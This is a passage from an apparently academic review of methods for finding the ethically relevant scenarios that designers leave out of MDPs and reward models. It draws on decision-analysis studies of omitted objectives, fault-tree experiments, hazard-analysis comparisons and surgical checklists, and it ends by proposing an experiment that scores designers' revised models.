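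However, a push can have many explanations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out that pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table and change its posture. They let the person change the scene instead of the robot's movement. If moving the laptop makes the robot's movement acceptable, the laptop must have been the problem.

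In one simulated test, a laptop stood next to a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. No model learned from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered. When learning from changes to the scene, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others learned to avoid too much. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. It could make this distinction only because the researchers had already included "open" among the attributes of a cup. The researchers also produced all the training examples and have yet to run a user study, so it isn't known whether ordinary users would find it natural to correct a robot this way.

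The idea could be useful in interviews without a robot. A designer could describe a particular cut to residents and ask what would have to be different about the evening for the cut to be acceptable, instead of asking what the plant should do. Someone might answer "if my mother weren't at home", which would reveal a missing factor. Nobody seems to have tested this use.

### Sorting scenarios into known and unknown

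Car makers have a standard for hazards that nobody has identified yet. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, either because a function is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Here is the same division applied to the power plant by analogy:

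| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An evening with plenty of spare capacity | A street festival that turns out not to matter |
| **Hazardous** | A cut while residents rely on ventilators, once the designer has learned of them | The same cut before anyone has thought of ventilators |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They turn unknown scenarios into known ones by analysing the design for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They then improve the function or restrict where it may operate, and test whether the known hazards are under control. They use methods such as long test drives and randomised simulations to look for hazards that the analysis missed, and they keep monitoring the cars after release.

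Finding a rare scenario through testing can take a very long time. If an unknown harmful scenario occurs in one shortage in 1,000, the plant would need about 3,000 shortages for a 95% chance of encountering it. At 20 shortages a year, that would take 150 years. A single power plant gathers experience much more slowly than a large fleet of cars can, so its designers would have to rely more on analysis and on what other utilities have learned.

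An ethical counterpart would first need a way to recognise harm. A test car's sensors detect a collision, but the plant records only that a neighbourhood's demand is UNFULFILLED. After each cut, somebody would have to ask households what happened, including those that don't normally complain. Scenario descriptions would also have to cover people and their circumstances, not just demand and equipment.

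The designers would then need to decide how much remaining harm is acceptable and to whom. An average is not enough, because a low rate for the whole town could hide that neighbourhood B suffers nearly all the harm. They would also need rules for trials. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and how often they occur. Designers could use severity and reversibility to limit a trial to short cuts that a dispatcher can reverse, and exclude anything that might cause an injury.

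### Assuring ethics through simulation

*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*, a preprint from September 2026, proposes a process with similar aims. It defines ethics assurance as grounds for justified confidence that "identified and mitigated moral risks enable mission success". Its example is a group of drones that drive birds away from airport runways. The process is meant for autonomous agents that score their options with penalties, so it applies to MDPs only by analogy.

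The process, called CASA-RT, has five phases that the team repeats for as long as the system is in use:

1. Contextualise: identify the stakeholders, the organisation's rules and the conditions in which the drones will fly.
2. Anchor: choose the factors and uncertainties from which to build scenarios.
3. Structure: build the scenarios and models, and run the experiments.
4. Assess: work out what the results mean for operations, policies and people.
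5. Red team: challenge the assumptions, values and ways of thinking behind the models.

The simulated drones take account of ten concepts, including collisions, injuries, the stress they cause by flying too close to birds, and a fair division of energy use among the drones. Including stress improves on a model that only counts birds on the runway, but none of the ten concepts concerns nests. The simulation therefore treats driving a bird off its eggs like driving away a bird that was just passing through. Running more scenarios with the same ten concepts would not expose the difference.

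The fifth phase is the most likely to expose it, provided that the team includes somebody who knows about birds. The preprint suggests asking, for example, whether everyone in the organisation really shares its official values, but it describes this phase only briefly and concentrates on how to score actions and resolve conflicts between penalties. It reports no results from the simulated missions, so there is no evidence yet that the process finds risks a team would otherwise miss.

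According to the preprint, the validity of the process depends on the experts who choose the concepts, design the penalties and interpret the results. The definition is similarly limited because it covers only risks that someone has identified. An airport could complete all five phases, obtain the confidence it wanted and still have drones chasing birds off their nests if nobody had identified that risk.

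## How much do these procedures find that designers miss?

All the procedures described so far rely on somebody thinking of a harm, and few of the studies behind them compared people who used the procedure with people who didn't. Decision analysis, the field that helps people structure difficult choices, has better measurements, but they concern decisions such as where to study, so they apply to MDP designers only by analogy.

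### What people leave out of their own lists

In decision analysis, an objective is something a person wants to achieve by making a decision, much like a reward attribute. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies in which business students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and matched these to the ones they had written. A ticked objective without a match was something they cared about but had left out.

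| Decision | Students analysed | Objectives ticked | On their own list | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time MBA, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, still to choose | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the omissions as nearly half, but these averages are slightly more than half. Extra time didn't seem to help much. The internship group had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

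The omitted objectives mattered to the participants. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship group gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had written themselves and 6.8 to those they had left out. They gave 4.7 to an objective that few of them had ticked and 2.9 to one that the researchers had added to test attention. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week after making their lists. Of these students, 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

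Ticking a box is easier than writing a line, so some students may have ticked objectives they hardly cared about. The low ratings for the two comparison items suggest that this was not the main cause of the omissions. The number of omissions also depends on how finely the researchers divide the master list. On the other hand, students were generous in matching their own objectives to the list. One counted "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as meeting senior managers, which hid an omission.

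The paper also describes a case at Seagate, then the world's largest maker of disk drives, which had bought about a dozen software firms and needed common objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of these, or 36%, and only one named more than half. This evidence is weaker than the student studies in one respect, because the executives approved the combined list as a group instead of each ticking the objectives they personally recognised.

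For a designer looking for ethical distinctions, the most worrying result in the paper is probably that only one of the 12 executives named an objective for society, although Keeney's questions covered it. All 12 named an objective for the software business itself, and six named one for customers.

The table of who named what also shows how much a group can add to one person's list. Three executives picked at random would have named about 72% of the 39 objectives between them on average, and six would have named about 90%. But a group of six would have had only a 50% chance of including the one executive who thought of society. The 72% and 90% figures also overstate how much a group finds, because the 39 objectives exclude any that none of the 12 executives thought of.

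### Do reviewers notice what is missing?

A designer might ask a colleague to check the finished list of states for gaps. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied a similar task. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The study's tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches and one for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

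Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the results:

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
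| College students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The right-hand column comes from people of the same background who saw the full tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore look complete and make the system look safer.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. With the full tree, students gave 8% to "other" and mechanics gave 6%. When the same three branches were missing, students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other", while mechanics moved about 41%. Only 29 mechanics took part across the two versions, but later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*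 (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still didn't adjust fully.

An experienced dispatcher should therefore notice more gaps in the power plant's states than a new engineer. But if the designer shows either of them a tidy list of prices, demands and fulfilment and asks whether it looks complete, a yes is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

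### What gets people to list more

In a second paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the causes of omissions and for remedies. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then asked them why they had missed so many. The students blamed thinking too narrowly in 49% of the 78 usable answers and not thinking hard enough in 36%.

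The earlier data support the first explanation less strongly than they seem to. When the researchers sorted each student's objectives into four categories, the student's best category contained more self-written objectives than an even spread would give, and the worst contained fewer. But the researchers chose the best and worst categories after seeing the answers, so some difference would have appeared by chance.

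In the first of three experiments, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They added 4.5 more when they received a second page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But nobody received a second page without headings, so the gain may have come from the second attempt.

The second experiment gave 158 MBA students a single attempt, with one of three versions of the instructions:

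| What the page contained | Objectives written | Relevant objectives left out |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four sample objectives | 10.5 | 10.8 |

(The 10.5 is adjusted for the head start that the samples gave those students.) Students with headings wrote more objectives but left out just as many relevant ones, apparently because they described the same concerns in more detail. Students with samples left out more relevant objectives than those who started from a blank page. Psychologists have similarly found in memory tests that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The choice of samples may have added to the omissions, since three of the four were about reputation or rankings.

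In the third experiment, 295 students wrote an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests for more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

| Second request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
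|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

With the warning alone, students added five times as many objectives, and they added more when given higher targets. Adding headings to the warning increased the number only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. The students rated the added objectives almost as highly as the original ones (7.2 compared with 7.3), so the requests don't seem to have led them to add filler.

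Bond and colleagues report how many objectives students added in this experiment, but not how many relevant ones were still missing. The second experiment showed that a list can grow by a third and still omit as many relevant objectives as before, so the warning may help less than the table suggests.

### What this means for the form of a checklist

Many checklists end with a question such as "Is anything missing?" This is similar to asking people to review their lists, and 80% of the students who were asked to do that added nothing. A better prompt would assume that situations are missing and ask for a specific number of them. The power plant's designer might read: "Teams usually miss half of the situations that matter. Describe eight more in which cutting off a neighbourhood would be worse than this model assumes." Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the original list.

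The experiments also suggest that a designer should start with a blank page, then receive the warning and a target, then a set of headings, and only then read a full checklist. The checklist is still worth reading because even students who had responded well to a warning found many more relevant objectives on the master list. A designer should avoid a form that opens with three or four examples. If those examples are collisions, injuries and property damage, the designer may find it harder to think of a passenger who feels trapped.

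Each team member should go through these steps alone before the group meets, since people who hear a colleague's ideas may stop pursuing their own. The Seagate interviews also suggest adding a separate heading for people outside the organisation, though team members may still leave it blank.

Most decision models have no master list. A language model could draft one, but in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert found that the sets of objectives these models produced often left out important ones and repeated others. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, so newer models may do better.

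### Comparing hazard analyses

Leveson and Thomas's handbook reports that STPA has matched older methods in every comparison and found causes of accidents that those methods missed. Leveson developed STPA, so independent tests deserve more weight. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques for safety-critical software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a train door, an anti-lock brake and a system for avoiding aircraft collisions. With STPA, the students covered a wider range of software safety requirements but needed more time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the extra time.

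The team can matter as much as the method. For *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two hospital teams to apply FMEA to the same use of two antibiotics. Most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's. If two teams using the same method differ that much, a comparison with one team per method is weak evidence about which method finds more. The same caution applies to Guiochet's comparison of guide words with an earlier workshop.

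Disagreement between teams can be useful, however. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two teams that work independently can estimate the number of hazards in the same way. If one team finds $n_1$ hazards, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

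$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 20 ethically relevant scenarios for the power plant, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 6 = 50$. The teams have found 29 between them, so about 21 remain unfound.

This estimate is usually too low, because the formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice both teams think of the obvious ones, which makes the overlap large. In the Seagate table, pairs of executives shared between five and six objectives on average, which gives an estimated total of about 35, but the 12 executives together named 39. The overlap also gives no evidence of scenarios that nobody on either team could have known about, such as the Thursday clinic in neighbourhood B. Designers therefore have reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, and shouldn't stop just because it is low.

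### What surgical checklists can and can't show

The best-known test of whether a checklist improves results comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking whether antibiotics are due. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues compared outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

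Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals in the province, which had required them to report their checklist use. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed.

Several things may explain the difference. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that many teams in Ontario had probably not really used the checklist, even though hospitals reported that nearly everyone did. The eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, whereas those in Ontario were responding to a rule. Patients in Ontario were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the eight hospitals may have contributed to their gains.

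Leape's explanation should worry any company that plans to count completed ethics forms. But a surgical checklist is also easier to make work than an ethical one, because surgeons already know that patients may need antibiotics and the list keeps them from forgetting on a busy day. A checklist could similarly remind the plant's operators to update their record of homes with medical equipment each month. The results from surgery are weak evidence of whether a checklist would have led anyone to think of medical equipment in the first place.

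### Why ethical scenarios are harder to count

The students in the MBA studies were asked about their own wishes, on which they were experts. Designers have to think of harms to other people, many of whom live differently from them, so they probably miss more than half. Designers can make mistakes even with harms they know well, as Knox and colleagues found with crashes in driving rewards.

The method of these studies doesn't carry over directly either. Students who tick an objective are judging whether it is relevant to themselves, so their answer settles the question. If a designer reads "patients travel to a clinic in neighbourhood B" and doesn't tick it, the scenario may be irrelevant, or the designer may not understand why it matters. The patients would be better judges. There is also no complete list of ethical hazards to check the designer's answers against, whereas a safety engineer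 can at least plant a known fault in a circuit and see who finds it.

Counting items also ignores how much each one matters. A team that lists "spoiled food", "spoiled milk" and "spoiled insulin" has three items, but the insulin may matter more than everything else on its list. Each new factor enlarges the state space, and a procedure that buries one important distinction among 40 minor ones could leave the designer with a worse model than a procedure that produces three good ones.

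Finally, a designer can name a harm and still build a model that doesn't account for it, as in the earlier shortage example. A useful test therefore has to check whether the harms designers identify affect the policy.

### A test on people who build MDPs

The methods above suggest an experiment that would be much more informative than another workshop, although no single experiment could settle how well every procedure works.

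The researchers would begin with two or three tasks, such as managing power shortages and sending out delivery drones. For each task they would compile a reference list of ethically relevant scenarios from accident records and long interviews with the people affected, including home-care nurses and people on ventilators. They should not use any procedure under test to compile the list, because the list would then favour that procedure. For each scenario, they would write down two situations that look the same as far as the task is concerned and ask stakeholders how much worse one is than the other. They would finish the list before any designer took part.

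They would then recruit people who already build MDPs and give them a description of the task and a model that covers only the task. Everyone would start by listing missing scenarios alone. The researchers would then assign designers at random to four groups and give each group the same amount of time:

- One group would review their lists without further help.
- One would receive the warning and a target.
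- One would apply EHAZOP's guide words.
- One would talk to a home-care nurse or, for the drones, to somebody who lives under the flight path.

Afterwards, every designer would hand in a revised model, not just a list. The researchers would compute its optimal policy and run that policy in a detailed simulator that contains every scenario on the reference list. Let $H(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy in the simulator, including harm to people. If $\pi_0$ is the policy of the original model and $\pi^{*}$ is the policy of a model with every scenario included, the designer's score is

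$$\text{score} = \frac{H(\pi_0) - H(\pi)}{H(\pi_0) - H(\pi^{*})}$$

In the shortage example, the original policy has a cost of 29 and the best one has a cost of 13.16. A designer who adds only an average penalty for harm to patients scores 0, because the plant still always cuts off neighbourhood B. A designer who adds a factor and a penalty for B alone reaches a cost of 13.2 and scores 99.7%. Both designers thought of medical equipment, so counting items would rate them equally. Paraphrases add nothing to this score, and trivial distinctions add very little.

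The researchers should also report the harm to the worst-off group and the number of states each designer added.

Some designers will propose scenarios that aren't on the reference list. Ignoring these would penalise originality, but the researchers also need to avoid rewarding designers for inventing scenarios for the sake of it. They could mix the proposals with made-up ones, much as the internship study included a false objective, and ask stakeholders to rate them all without knowing the source of each.

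At the end, the designers would read the reference list and mark each scenario they had missed as something they knew but had forgotten, something they didn't know, or something they consider irrelevant. The remedy would depend on the answer. A warning or a checklist can help a designer who forgot, but one who had never heard of the Thursday clinic needs to talk to somebody who has. If designers reject scenarios that the people affected rate as serious, the two groups disagree about values, and prompting the designers won't resolve that.

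The experiment would need more people than most studies in this field. Suppose designers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a procedure raises the average score by 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 28 designers in each group, or 112 for all four. The user study by Svegliato and colleagues had seven participants. A smaller version of the experiment could compare only two groups, one given the warning and the other given the guide words. The warning takes a minute to read, so a design team has little reason to spend half a day on guide words if they don't raise scores more than the warning does.
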